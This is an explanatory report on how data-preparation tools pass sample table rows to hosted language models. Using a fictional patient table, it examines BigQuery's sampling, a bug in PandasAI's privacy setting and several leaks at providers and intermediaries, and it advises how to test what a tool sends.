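# Sending sample records to hosted language models in data-preparation tools: the privacy risks and how to sanitise samples first

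## How data-preparation tools use hosted language models

Data preparation turns raw tables into tables fit for analysis. A patient list exported from a clinic, or sales figures collected from forty shops, can contain misspelt categories, gaps, duplicate entries and dates in different formats. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), identifies three tasks that make up most of the work. Cleaning removes errors and inconsistencies, so that "7th April 2021" becomes "20210407". Integration joins tables from different sources, which means deciding whether two records describe the same customer, or whether "price" in one table means the same as "cost" in another. Enrichment adds labels and descriptions, such as a note that a column holds birth dates.

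Data-preparation tools are software that cleans, reformats, merges or checks tables before analysis. People used to do nearly all of this work with hand-written rules, and a programmer had to anticipate every form the data might take. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dates, where one column may hold both "Fri Jan 1st 10:36:28 2021" and "1996.07.10 AD at 15:08:56". A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, can often pick up the pattern from a few examples, so toolmakers have started to build such models into their products.

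Data-preparation tools often use a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers and which the tool reaches over a network. The company that runs the model is the provider. The tool sends the model a piece of text called the prompt. The rows or cell values that the tool copies from the table into the prompt are called the sample, and if the table contains information about people, the sample does too.

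### A five-row patient table

The clinic behind this table is fictional, and so are its patients. Cells in bold contain something to clean.

| Row | Name | Date of birth | Sex | Postcode | Phone | Diagnosis | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of value | direct identifier | quasi-identifier | quasi-identifier | quasi-identifier | direct identifier | health detail | health detail |
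| 1 | Mary Okafor | 03/04/1961 | F | 3056 | 0491 570 006 | **type 2 diabets** | 71.0 |
| 2 | Daniel Reyes | **1974-11-22** | M | 3121 | 0491 570 156 | asthma | 84.5 |
| 3 | Helen Tran | 17/09/1988 | F | 3071 | **0491-570-157** | hypertension | 62.3 |
| 4 | Peter Walsh | 30/06/1952 | M | **800** | 0491 570 158 | type 2 diabetes | 90.2 |
| 5 | Aisha Karimi | 08/12/1995 | F | 3044 | 0491 570 159 | migraine | **710** |

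Most of the errors are common ones. Australian postcodes have four digits, but a spreadsheet that treats Darwin's 0800 as a number drops the leading zero. Nobody weighs 710 kilograms, so the weight in row 5 is probably missing a decimal point.

The name and the phone number here are direct identifiers, meaning that each points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other values. Thousands of people share Mary Okafor's postcode, and about half of them share her sex, but few are likely to share her date of birth too. If 25,000 people live in the postcode, eighty years of possible birth dates (about 29,000) and two sexes give some 58,000 combinations, more than twice the number of residents. Most residents will then have a combination to themselves, and anyone with another list of names and birth dates can look them up.

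The diagnosis and weight seldom identify anyone, although a very rare disease might. A stranger who identified Mary would learn her diagnosis and weight.

### Why column names are not enough

A "date of birth" column has the same heading whether its dates come in one format or three, so a tool that sent only the headings and kept the rows local would give the model no way to detect mixed formats. *TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight table in which the same time of day appears as 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM, while the clean table needs 07:30.

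Cleaning one patient's record can require data from another's. Mary's birth date, 03/04/1961, could be 3 April or 4 March, and nothing else in her row shows which. Helen Tran's, 17/09/1988, must have the day first because there is no seventeenth month, which suggests that Mary's does too.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *ProfiliTable*, using the example of standardising a currency column. An older tool, CleanAgent, labels the type of each column but does not inspect the cells while writing its code, so it has no basis for mapping both "yuan" and "RMB" to the code CNY. Their own system, also called ProfiliTable, inspects the cells first. On 90 single-step table tasks, with both systems using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ProfiliTable averaged 89.7 points out of 100 and CleanAgent averaged 45.9. Access to values can't explain the whole gap, since ProfiliTable also retries after failures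 and draws on a library of ready-made code. But its scores also fell when Liu and colleagues replaced its active exploration with a fixed summary of basic column information.

Real values also help because the model may already have information about the thing in the row. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a table of films in which some cells held a range of years instead of a single year. They replaced the films' real names with invented ones made of English words and left the ranges unchanged. The share of years that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired correctly fell from 91% to 18%. Famous films are close to a worst case for hiding names, whereas a model presumably has no stored facts about an individual such as Mary Okafor. A tool maker who measures quality on public tables of films and hospitals will therefore find that hiding names reduces quality, even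 though it may not do so for patient records.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at the clinic asks a tool to put all the birth dates into one format.

The tool first chooses which rows to send. It may take the first few, draw them at random, or pick them for variety. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) reports a 2023 test of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, in which three example rows gave the best results. Other tools send far more. Cocoon-Cleaner, covered in a 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues, sends batches of sampled values, around 1,000 for each column.

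Newer tools let the model choose some of the data it receives. In ProfiliTable, the model can request a look at the data, read the result and make another request, for up to seven steps. It can request every unique value in a column, which is a short list for currencies but would be the clinic's entire patient list for the name column. The model's requests depend on the instruction and how the model interprets it, so the analyst may not know in advance what data the tool will send.

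Next the tool turns the rows into text. A system from IBM Research, which Akella and Narayanam (2025), in *Data Wrangling Task Automation Using Code-Generating Language Models*, describe in detail, puts each row on its own line with semicolons between the values. In that layout the start of the clinic's table would look like this:

```
Mary Okafor;03/04/1961;F;3056;0491 570 006;type 2 diabets;71.0
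Daniel Reyes;1974-11-22;M;3121;0491 570 156;asthma;84.5
```

This is ordinary readable text, which doesn't mark a phone number any differently from the word "asthma". The tool adds instructions around it. In IBM's prompt, the instructions are to write Python code, detect patterns in the examples, and return "Unknown" where the model finds none. The tool then sends the whole prompt over the network, usually through an encrypted connection.

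The model returns either code or a set of corrected values, which the tool applies to the table. Often the tool has to send further requests, and these can include records that were never in the sample. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that tries the new code on a few rows and, if the code crashes, sends the error message back to the model for a repair. Python's standard error message for an unexpected date contains the date itself. So if the first prompt held only Mary's row and the code failed on Daniel Reyes's row, the second prompt could include "1974-11-22".

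### Sending a few rows or sending them all

The two kinds of answer belong to two different designs, and the difference decides how many patients a cleaning job exposes.

In code generation, the model receives a few rows and writes a program, which then runs on the data holder's side over the whole table. For the birth dates, the program might try day/month/year, then year-month-day, write the result in one standard form and leave anything else alone. However many rows the table has, the program needs no further calls to the model. Akella and Narayanam compared this with asking the model about each row in turn. To fill in missing values in an airline table, the row-wise method needed 1,376 calls and reached an accuracy of 0.97, while code generation needed 20 calls and reached 0.99. Results on a supermarket's product list were similar. The airline data are synthetic, and the missing country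 names probably follow from other columns by regular rules, which a program can apply easily.

Two features of the IBM system affect privacy, though its designers introduced them for other reasons. To save computing, it first identifies the columns relevant to the task and drops the rest. A tool that did this well would never send phone numbers when the task involved only birth dates. The system also writes several versions of the code from different portions of the data and combines their results by voting, which can expose more records. A job that made twenty calls with ten new rows each would send up to 200 records, even though each call contained only a few rows.

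TabClean shows how much the designs can differ in cost and disclosure on a large table. Wang and colleagues had people correct 150 rows of a 200,000-row table of tax records. OpenAI's models received a statistical profile of those rows plus selected examples, and wrote a program that cleaned the full table. The models read and wrote about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, for eight cents. IterClean, which prompts the model cell by cell, disclosed more data, used roughly 124 million tokens and cost $93.49. Wang and colleagues estimated from a sample that it repaired almost nothing correctly.

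A small sample can still be a large part of a small table. *ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025) presents a system that also generates code to answer questions about tables. The system gives the model what the paper calls a schema. A schema normally describes a table's structure without its contents, but this one lists five unique values from each column. For the clinic's table, those values include every name, phone number and diagnosis.

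Row-by-row cleaning sends every record to the model, though tools usually group several rows in each prompt. Yang and colleagues split each 1,000-row table into 50 prompts of 20 rows, and the model returned a list of corrections, each with a row, a column and a new value. For Mary's record, the reply would give row 1, "diagnosis", "type 2 diabetes", so both the prompt and the reply would contain health information. The study's hospital table has columns for name, address, ZIP code and phone number, all of which were included in the prompts. Those are public details of hospitals, but if the clinic cleaned a patient table of the same size and structure this way, it would send its provider the records of 1,000 people.

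People choose to send every record mainly because some errors follow no rule. A program can reformat any date, but it can't anticipate every typing slip, such as "diabets". On the hospital table, where the typical error is a single wrong character, TabClean repaired 77% of the errors and IterClean repaired 91%. Wang and colleagues suggest that sparse identifiers and address-like fields need more outside evidence than their program had. If that holds more widely, the temptation to send every record is strongest for the columns that identify people. This is only one table, however, and HoloClean, an older statistical system with no language model, also repaired 91%.

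Matching records across tables can also involve sending personal data. To judge directly whether "M. Okafor" in the clinic's list is the Mary Okafor in a hospital's list, a model needs both records in the prompt, and the useful evidence is likely to be the phone number and the birth date.

Some tools sit between the two designs. In *AutoDCWorkflow* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the model picks the relevant column and then chooses from a short menu of operations, which the free program OpenRefine carries out. In the paper's example, the misspellings "SCHOOOL" and "RESTUARANT" spoil a count of facility types in a list of inspected premises. One operation merges variant spellings, and the model has to specify the wrong spellings and their replacement. The prompt therefore needs to include the column's distinct values, however many rows there are. That might be a few dozen strings for facility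 types or diagnoses, but most of the column's entries for surnames.

### Who handles the prompt, and what can go wrong

So far the clinic has been sending its rows to "the provider", as if there were only one other party. If the tool is a web service, the prompt first reaches the company that sells the tool. That vendor may use a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many different models through a single account. Vendor and gateway are both intermediaries, companies whose systems handle the prompt on its way from the data holder to the provider. The provider in turn may rent its machines from a cloud host, and any of these companies may have subcontractors that store logs or monitor for faults. A script that the clinic writes itself and connects directly to the provider has a much shorter chain. (What named commercial tools send, and to whom, is the subject of the next section.)

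Encryption protects the text as it travels between companies, but not from the companies themselves, because a gateway normally decrypts a request to route it and the provider's model works on readable text.

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) traces a prompt from the user's input through the provider's interface to the model and back, and shows where the provider may log both the prompt and the answer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published the report. An outside expert, Isabel Barbera, wrote it, and the EDPB warns that it does not necessarily reflect its official position. The dangers it lists fall into four kinds of harm, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can fail to address the others.

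The most familiar risk is exposure in transit or storage, where someone reads the rows without permission by intercepting a badly encrypted connection, breaking into an account or getting at the logs. Barbera adds that outside cloud hosts and third-party tools have their own weaknesses, so each added service gives an intruder another place to try.

Retention means storing prompts and answers after the provider has served the request. Providers keep logs to find faults and improve their service, and Barbera notes that a provider without a retention policy could keep them indefinitely. Stored logs can leak later, or a court can demand them, even if nobody has read them. Someone could also rebuild a good part of a patient list from the logs of ten cleaning jobs that each sent a different sample of it.

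The provider may also use logged prompts to train a later model, which could then reproduce Mary's details for a stranger. According to Barbera, providers often anonymise and filter the text before training on it, but she lists the failure of those filters as a risk.

Privacy law in the EU and many other places requires an organisation to have a legal ground before it passes personal data to another company, and sets stricter conditions for health data. Much of Barbera's advice concerns the person typing, whom the provider can warn not to enter anything sensitive. In data preparation, that person is the analyst. Mary Okafor typed nothing, saw no warning and may never have heard of the tool. If the clinic had no legal ground for sending her row, it broke the law by sending it, even if every company that received the row deleted it a second later without leaking it or training on it.

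## What two tools send: BigQuery data preparation and PandasAI

The number of patients whose data the clinic exposes depends on which tool its analyst uses. BigQuery is Google's cloud service for storing and querying very large tables, and its data-preparation feature uses Google's own model, Gemini. PandasAI is a free Python library that works with models from many providers. People mostly use it to ask questions about a table in plain English, but the code it gets back from the model can also reformat or merge tables. Anyone can read PandasAI's code and watch the requests it makes, which is how users discovered that it was sending rows they had set it to withhold. BigQuery's customers have to rely on Google's account of what its feature sends.

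### BigQuery's 10,000-row sample

According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery data preparation overview*, opening a table runs a job under the analyst's credentials, even if the analyst hasn't asked Gemini anything. The job copies a sample of the rows into a temporary table in the customer's project, and Gemini uses the sample and the schema to suggest cleaning steps. Each suggestion comes with a short description and the SQL code to carry it out. If the analyst accepts, BigQuery runs the code over the full table, as other code-generation tools do.

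BigQuery samples 10,000 records from an ordinary table. For a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) or a table stored outside BigQuery, it picks a representative 10,000 from the first million records. The sample in the customer's project expires after about 24 hours, but that limit doesn't apply to anything Gemini has already received.

Google does not state how many of the 10,000 rows go into a prompt, so it could be all of them. Google Cloud's *Security, privacy, and compliance for Gemini in BigQuery* says only that the context sent with a prompt "can include sampling data from tables and job histories". Analysts can also add to what is sent when they type a corrected value into a cell as an example to improve the suggestions, because Google sends the user's interactions to Gemini along with the data.

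The data goes to what Google calls a Gemini data centre. Google processes data held in the United States or the European Union within that jurisdiction and all other data globally, according to Google Cloud's *Where Gemini in BigQuery processes your data*. The clinic in this report's example is Australian, so its sample could go abroad even if it kept its table in Melbourne. Gemini in BigQuery also falls outside Assured Workloads, Google's package of controls for customers with strict regulatory duties, such as government agencies. A customer that depends on Assured Workloads for compliance would have to leave the feature off.

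Google's terms on data use are fairly protective. Google Cloud promises not to train its models on prompts, answers or schema information unless the customer opts in, not to retain the context, and to limit and audit its staff's access. These promises cover features in general release. Some other features are available only through a tester programme. According to Google Cloud's *data governance* page, customers in that programme can choose to share data for product improvement, but Google does not use it to train Gemini.

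Google Cloud states that it offers no controls to filter or block particular information from going to Gemini, so the clinic can't set the feature to skip the phone column. It could instead build a view without the names and phone numbers and open that. Since Gemini can access only what the user can access, the clinic should give the analyst's account access to the view but not to the table behind it.

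### One person's chance of being in the sample

Suppose a hospital network has a table of one million patients, including Mary Okafor, and BigQuery samples 10,000 rows, with every row equally likely to be chosen. Mary has a 1% chance of being in the sample.

By the next day the sample has expired, and opening the table again can draw a new one. Mary's chance of escaping one sample is 0.99, so her chance of escaping *n* independent samples is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and her chance of being in at least one is

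1 − 0.99ⁿ

Over 20 samples, taken once each working day for about a month, this comes to 18%. It passes 50% at the 69th sample. Across the whole table, the 20 samples would include about 182,000 different patients.

That is the chance of entering the sample. The chance of entering a prompt also depends on how many of the sampled rows go to Gemini, which Google doesn't publish. If all 10,000 do, the two chances are equal. If only 100 do, Mary's chance over 20 samples drops to 0.2%, and about 2,000 patients are affected instead of 182,000. If the table has 10,000 rows or fewer, the first day's sample could include every patient.

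A tool that always sends the first rows exposes the same people every time. If it sends five, Mary's row in the clinic's table is sent whenever the analyst uses the tool, while the patient in row 6 is not at risk until someone re-sorts the table. Five people is far fewer than 182,000, but their details are in every log that any provider keeps. They are also seldom a random sample. In a table sorted by patient number, they are probably the clinic's longest-standing patients.

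BigQuery's rule for views is also somewhat uneven. In a view of five million records, BigQuery can sample only patients among the first million.

### PandasAI's early protections

PandasAI is named after pandas, the standard Python library for working with tables. In pandas, the "head" of a table is its first few rows, normally five. Mal (2023), in *Summertime Sadness ft. PandasAI*, examined an early version of PandasAI, which put the head and the user's question into a fixed prompt, received Python code from the model, and ran the code on the full table.

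PandasAI's developers intended to alter the head before sending it. The early documentation describes replacing sensitive values with randomly generated ones and shuffling the rest. The version 1.1 announcement lists emails, phone numbers and credit card details as the sensitive values, and states that shuffling made the remaining data unidentifiable.

The clinic's table suggests otherwise. PandasAI would have replaced the phone numbers, but names and birth dates are not among the examples of sensitive values. If it only shuffled them, the provider would still receive the real names of five patients. If it shuffled each column separately, "Mary Okafor" might appear beside Daniel Reyes's birth date and Helen Tran's hypertension. But with only five rows, a random shuffle would put Mary's own diagnosis beside her name one time in five, so on average one of the five names would be sent with the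 correct diagnosis.

Shuffling also makes some cleaning harder. It doesn't hide mixed date formats, but it would stop a model from checking a postcode against the suburb in the same row. Random phone numbers could be worse, since they might not reproduce the stray hyphens that the analyst wanted to remove.

Users who wanted more protection could turn on `enforce_privacy`, which was off by default in PandasAI's early code. PandasAI then sent the column names but no rows. The developers wrote in the version 1.1 announcement that withholding the sample gave the model less information and led to "higher chances of it generating erroneous content in certain cases". They gave no figures, but the examples of mixed dates and currencies in the previous section make the claim easy to believe.

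The developers' answer was the custom head, a small table that the user writes and that PandasAI sends instead of the real first rows. It can consist entirely of invented records (a later section covers how to make them). They pointed out that it might also improve the results, because the user can pick more relevant examples. The clinic could include one invented patient for each date format, whereas the real first five rows might all use the same format. PandasAI's *Custom Head* page for version 2 still recommends the option to people who don't want to share sensitive information.

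### How rows went out with the privacy setting on

Mal had already found in 2023 that `enforce_privacy` removed the rows from the prompt when given a single table, but not when given a list of several tables. Mal put this down to a small bug and sent the developers a fix.

On 4 May 2024, gDanzel (2024) reported a second failure, in version 2.0.36, in *enforce_privacy dose not work?*. The test asked for the three countries with the highest GDP with `enforce_privacy` on, but the prompt that PandasAI printed still contained the sample data. Another user had the same problem and wrote that the setting had worked up to version 2.0.28.

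At the end of May a user called patlac traced the cause. PandasAI had separate routines for converting a table into text formats such as JSON and CSV. The JSON routine checked both `enforce_privacy` and the custom head, but the CSV routine checked neither and added the real rows whatever the user had chosen.

*Recent Releases of pandas-ai*, ecosyste.ms' collection of the notes for each version, lists a fix to the privacy setting in version 2.0.27, meant to ensure that only the custom head or the schema went to the model. Two versions later, in 2.0.29, the developers made CSV the default format. Most likely, they had put the check in one routine and then switched everyone to another that lacked it. The notes give no reason for the switch, but cost is a plausible one, since Mal had found in 2023 that using CSV cut a small request from 376 tokens to 340.

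patlac suggested two workarounds. One was to edit the library so that it converted an empty table with the right headings. The other was to add written descriptions of the columns, because PandasAI then used a third format, YAML, whose routine relied on the JSON one and so did check the setting. Two analysts could therefore turn on the same privacy option and get opposite results, depending on whether they had filled in an optional description that seemed to have nothing to do with privacy.

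There is no sign that the developers fixed this in version 2. The bug report has no linked code change, and none of the later release notes listed on ecosyste.ms mentions a fix. The developers may have fixed it without saying so, but anyone still running version 2 should assume the setting doesn't work until they have tested it.

PandasAI version 3 sends real rows, and its documentation describes no way to withhold them. According to the *NL Layer* page, the model receives the question, the table headers and five to ten rows. The page describes four settings, which choose the model, save logs, print logs and limit retries. The *migration guide* lists the custom head as removed and doesn't mention `enforce_privacy`. In the 2025 proposal *serialization of columns added into the definition of the table*, the version 3 conversion routine takes only the table and the type of SQL as inputs, with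 no privacy setting.

PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* page for version 3 describes a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network connection in which the model's code can run. PandasAI recommends it for handling sensitive data. The sandbox protects the clinic's computers from harmful code, but it doesn't keep patient data from the model, because the prompt containing data on five to ten patients is sent before the model writes any code.

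Analysts who upgrade from version 2 of PandasAI to version 3 might also wrongly assume that their custom head still works. According to PandasAI's *Backwards Compatibility* page, version 2's main way of loading a table still works in version 3, so an old script may run without errors.

In version 3, the analyst has to protect the data before PandasAI receives the table. The analyst can give PandasAI a table of invented rows and run the returned code separately on the real table.

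Other toolmakers still let users limit the sample. Exploratory, a data-analysis program, has an AI feature for reshaping tables. *How to Set the Default Sample Data Size for AI Data Wrangling* gives its default sample size as 30. Setting it to zero sends only column names and types. Exploratory says that a larger sample gives better suggestions, and that zero is enough for jobs that don't depend on the values themselves. Deleting a column is one such job, but sorting free text into categories depends on the values.

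### Results and error messages

Setting the sample size to zero affects only the first prompt. After the model writes its code, the tool runs it on the real table and may send some of the output back to the model.

The makers of datasight, a tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries, have published an unusually full list of what it sends. As datasight's *What the AI sees* sets out, a request can contain:

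- table and column names, column types and the number of rows in each table
- the user's own description of the data and example queries
- the question and the conversation so far
- a small sample of the query's results, typically a few rows, which the model uses to write an answer in plain English.

The same page states that "Raw data values are never uploaded", but makes an exception for result samples. That exception could expose the clinic's patients. Suppose the analyst asks which patients have an impossible weight. The first prompt contains column names but no patient data. The model writes a query for weights above 300 kg, and datasight runs it and gets back Aisha Karimi's record. If the query asked for every column, her name, phone number and diagnosis can then go to the provider so that the model can write a sentence about the result.

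Cleaning makes this worse than ordinary analysis would, because an analyst looking for errors asks for the odd rows, and the results are almost inevitably individual records. A request for average weight by postcode, by contrast, returns figures that cover many people.

datasight can also send the same value more than once, because it sends the earlier questions, queries and answers again as context with each follow-up question. If the first answer in a ten-question session names Aisha, her name goes out with the nine questions that follow. The makers warn about this and advise starting a new chat to clear the earlier context. They also warn that column names and example queries can be sensitive. An example query that looks up one patient by name would put that name in every request, even if the query never ran.

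Tools commonly return results to the model. ThoughtSpot's *Spotter 3 data handling* page describes an analytics product that sends query results back to language models when a question takes several steps. LlamaIndex's *pandas query engine* uses one prompt containing the head of the table and a separate one for composing the answer. Code can also print values as it runs, and the model receives those values too if the tool lets it read the output. ProfiliTable's repeated inspection of the data works in much the same way, except that the purpose of that step is to show data to the model.

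Error messages are easier to overlook, because nobody chooses what goes in them. A request to repair crashed code can include the value that caused the crash, as with Daniel Reyes's birth date in the previous section. According to the notes that ecosyste.ms collected for version 2.0.15, PandasAI added the trace to its error prompt, so it sends Python's account of where the program failed and why, as well as the error message. Version 3 allows up to three retries by default. Each repair can get the code past one bad cell only for it to fail on another, so one job could disclose several values. A failure in the name or phone column would send a direct identifier.

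The design of an assistant for Splunk, a system for searching computer logs, would close most of this channel. In the default mode that Splunk's *Privacy Tiers* page describes, the model receives one line about each result, such as "Returned 47 rows in 320ms." Every outgoing message has to pass through a single function that produces this summary. Search results and outgoing messages also have different types in the code, so a version that puts a result directly into a message fails the compiler's checks and cannot be built. This design is meant to rule out mistakes like PandasAI's bug, which came from relying on each conversion routine to check the setting.

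Splunk hasn't yet shown that this approach works in practice, because version 0.0.5 shipped with all calls to the model switched off pending an internal review. The approach also has an obvious drawback, since the model can write that a search found 47 rows but not which user had the most failed logins.

For more detailed answers, administrators can choose a mode that adds summary statistics for each column, including the most common values and the highest and lowest numbers. These statistics can reveal individual values. On the clinic's table, the highest weight is 710, which belongs to Aisha alone. By default, the mode lists up to ten common values per column, so it would list every value in a five-row table. It masks values in columns whose names match a list of patterns, but the list is suited to computer logs, with patterns such as email, username, IP address and account. The clinic's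 "Name" and "Phone" columns aren't on the list, so their values aren't masked.

### Checking what a tool sends

gDanzel found the PandasAI bug by printing the prompt, not by reading the documentation, which would have given the wrong answer. Anyone about to use a tool on personal data can do the same.

Some tools have built-in logs. PandasAI can print its activity on the screen, and version 3 saves logs to `pandasai.log` by default. DBeaver, a database program, sends only table and column names, according to its *Data privacy* page, and has an option to record the entire AI request so that users can check. LlamaIndex can print its prompt templates, which show where the rows will go, but users have to look at a real request to see which rows were sent.

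The tool itself writes these logs, so they may be incomplete, and it is safer to record the requests separately. Many tools let users change the address requests go to, and PandasAI added this for OpenAI's models in version 2.0.25. The analyst can enter the address of a small program on their own computer that saves each request to a file and forwards it to the provider.

The test should use invented data, or it will cause the disclosure it is meant to detect. The analyst can copy the clinic's column headings and fill the table with values unlikely to turn up by accident, such as a patient named Zqorva Plimthwick who weighs 613.7 kg. The table should be messy in the same ways as the real one. After running a normal cleaning job, the analyst searches the saved requests for those values and for variants of them, because a tool may rewrite 19/07/1903 as 1903-07-19 before sending it.

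One clean result is not enough, because the 2023 failure in PandasAI appeared only with several tables, and the 2024 failure only in newer versions and only without column descriptions. A useful test therefore covers one table and then two, the optional features on and off, a follow-up question, and a cell that will make the code crash. The analyst should repeat it after every update. If anyone later runs the tool on real patient records with logging still on, the log becomes another copy of those records and needs the same protection as the table.

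None of this works for BigQuery, because the request to Gemini starts inside Google's systems, where a program on the analyst's computer can't intercept it. Google Cloud also provides no audit logs of prompts and responses for Gemini in BigQuery. Unless Google tells the clinic how many rows it sends, the clinic should assume that Gemini receives the whole sample.

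## Two exposures: a flood-relief spreadsheet and the 302.ai leak

After the 2022 floods, the Australian state of New South Wales set up the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program, which offers to buy flood-prone homes, help pay to rebuild them, or make them safer, for example by raising them. The NSW Reconstruction Authority is responsible for the program. According to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*, a former contractor to the authority uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' details to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025, without authorisation.

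A worker uploaded this file by hand, and no data-preparation tool took a sample. The authority hasn't said what the worker wanted ChatGPT to do with the file. But the applicants were in the same position as Mary Okafor would be if the clinic's tool sent every row, because their records had gone to a provider they hadn't chosen without anyone asking them.

### What was in the spreadsheet

The file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* lists among the file's contents names and contact details, home or mailing addresses, dates of birth, sensitive health information and "limited financial commentary". The file contained no bank details and no driver's licence, Medicare, passport or tax file numbers. That makes it less useful for opening an account in someone's name, but it could still help a scammer phone a flood victim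 and pose as the government.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority's first public statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, estimated that the breach affected up to 3,000 people. Forensic analysts later confirmed 2,031, about one person for every six rows, so many applicants presumably appeared in several rows. The word "commentary" suggests that some cells held written notes, which would help explain why analysts had to check the file row by row instead of counting the entries in a name column.

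The authority announced the breach on a public holiday Monday, nearly seven months after the upload, and GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) followed on Tuesday 7 October. The authority blamed the delay on checking every row, but its statements don't give the date it discovered the upload, so it's hard to tell how much of the delay the checking explains.

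### The cost when nobody finds misuse

The authority has found no evidence that any outsider obtained the data. In its first statement, it also said it could not rule out publication, and the state's cybersecurity agency, Cyber Security NSW, is still monitoring the internet and the dark web for the file. This monitoring can find data that someone posts or sells, but it can't detect someone who reads the file and tells no one.

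On 26 March 2026, a year after the upload, the NSW Reconstruction Authority published an entry in its register of breaches. The entry lists the length of time the information was available as "Ongoing", perhaps because the authority had no confirmation that OpenAI had deleted the file (the next section covers how long providers keep such data). The register is for breaches likely to cause serious harm to someone affected, yet the authority told applicants that the risk of misuse is low.

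Although there was no known misuse, the authority brought in forensic analysts and technical and legal specialists. It planned to email everyone who had dealt with the programme, including people whose data wasn't in the file, and arranged for a government identity-support service to write to those whose data was. It also offered counselling, promised to pay reasonable costs for replacing identity documents, and commissioned an independent review. It hasn't published a total cost. Most of this work would have been necessary even if OpenAI had deleted the file the same afternoon, because the authority would still have had to find out whose data was in the file and tell them.

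The authority at least had the file, so it could work out whose records were exposed. Suppose the clinic used BigQuery on a large patient table and later learned that someone had stolen its prompts. If the sample had expired and there was no log of the prompts, the clinic couldn't tell which patients were affected and might have to write to all of them.

The authority has published a short summary of the independent review, which found weaknesses in governance, training and data security. The review called for stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks of security controls. In response, the authority introduced its own data breach policy, added AI guidance to its privacy plan, expanded mandatory training and set up a dedicated privacy function. It reported the breach to the NSW Privacy Commissioner, but there is no sign of a published decision.

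Two of the remedies would have made this upload harder regardless of what the worker knew about the rules. The authority now limits manual downloads from core systems such as SmartyGrants and has added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. Neither would do much about an approved data-preparation tool connected to the organisation's tables, since the tool can send rows without anyone downloading or uploading anything.

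### The files that 302.ai left open

The flood victims' data went directly to OpenAI. Many prompts reach a provider through an intermediary such as 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open to the public in a bucket, or storage area, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), images, video and audio took up nearly all of the 22.72 terabytes, and the text included more than 144,000 chat logs. Each log recorded the user's prompts, the answers, the model, the times and the cost, and some contained dates of birth, genders, contact details and home addresses.

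The bucket also held more than 26,000 ZIP archives of conversation data, including files users had attached. An analyst who attached a table for cleaning could have left the whole table there, not just the few rows a careful tool might have sampled. Tech Times UK mentions documents that people seem to have uploaded for private analysis, but no patient tables.

Some of 302.ai's customers were businesses. Cybernews found several logs from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer, which it did not name. Few of the people who wrote to that chatbot can have known that 302.ai was storing their conversations.

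302.ai's files went offline after the researchers contacted the company. The Tech Times UK report includes no explanation from 302.ai and no start date for the exposure. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had viewed or downloaded the files. That doesn't rule out criminal access, because outside researchers can see that a bucket is open but usually can't see who else has accessed it. Only the owner's access logs would show that, if the owner kept any.

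The maker of Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that also passes messages to other companies' models, made a similar mistake. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a misconfigured database that let a researcher access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* says the app's maker fixed the problem within hours of the researcher's report in January 2026.

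### Why a provider's promises don't bind an intermediary

A provider makes its promises about data to its own customers. If the clinic buys access through a reseller, the provider makes those promises to the reseller, and the clinic's agreement is with the reseller.

Suppose the provider has promised the reseller zero data retention, meaning it doesn't keep prompts and answers, subject to stated exceptions. The clinic's tool sends a prompt containing Mary Okafor's row. The reseller saves a copy, for billing or to show the clinic its past chats, and forwards the prompt to the provider, which returns the cleaning code and deletes everything. The provider has kept its promise, but the reseller still has Mary's row. How long the reseller keeps it depends on its own terms and on whether it follows them.

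The chain can be longer than this. The gateway OpenRouter forwards requests to many providers, and some of those may forward them again. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer. Users of an ordinary app can end up in such a chain without noticing. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI exposed some chats from the note-taking app Notion.

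OpenRouter lets customers restrict where their requests go. Setting `provider.zdr` to true sends requests only to services listed as offering zero data retention, and setting `provider.data_collection` to `deny` excludes providers that may store data. Opting out of training in the account settings is weaker, because it still allows providers that store prompts without training on them. All of these settings select providers by what they have promised, but can't make them keep those promises.

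### Thieves who used what they found

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test set up in advance to detect misuse, which investigators in New South Wales and at Cybernews could only look for afterwards. Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos, where HD Moore is chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys for an empty account at Amazon's cloud service. Only someone who had read the prompt would have had reason to use the keys, and each key could be traced to the request that contained it.

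*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Within hours they tried some of the keys in those requests, searched for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. This is proven misuse, although the victim was a decoy. Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the companies were processing both together.

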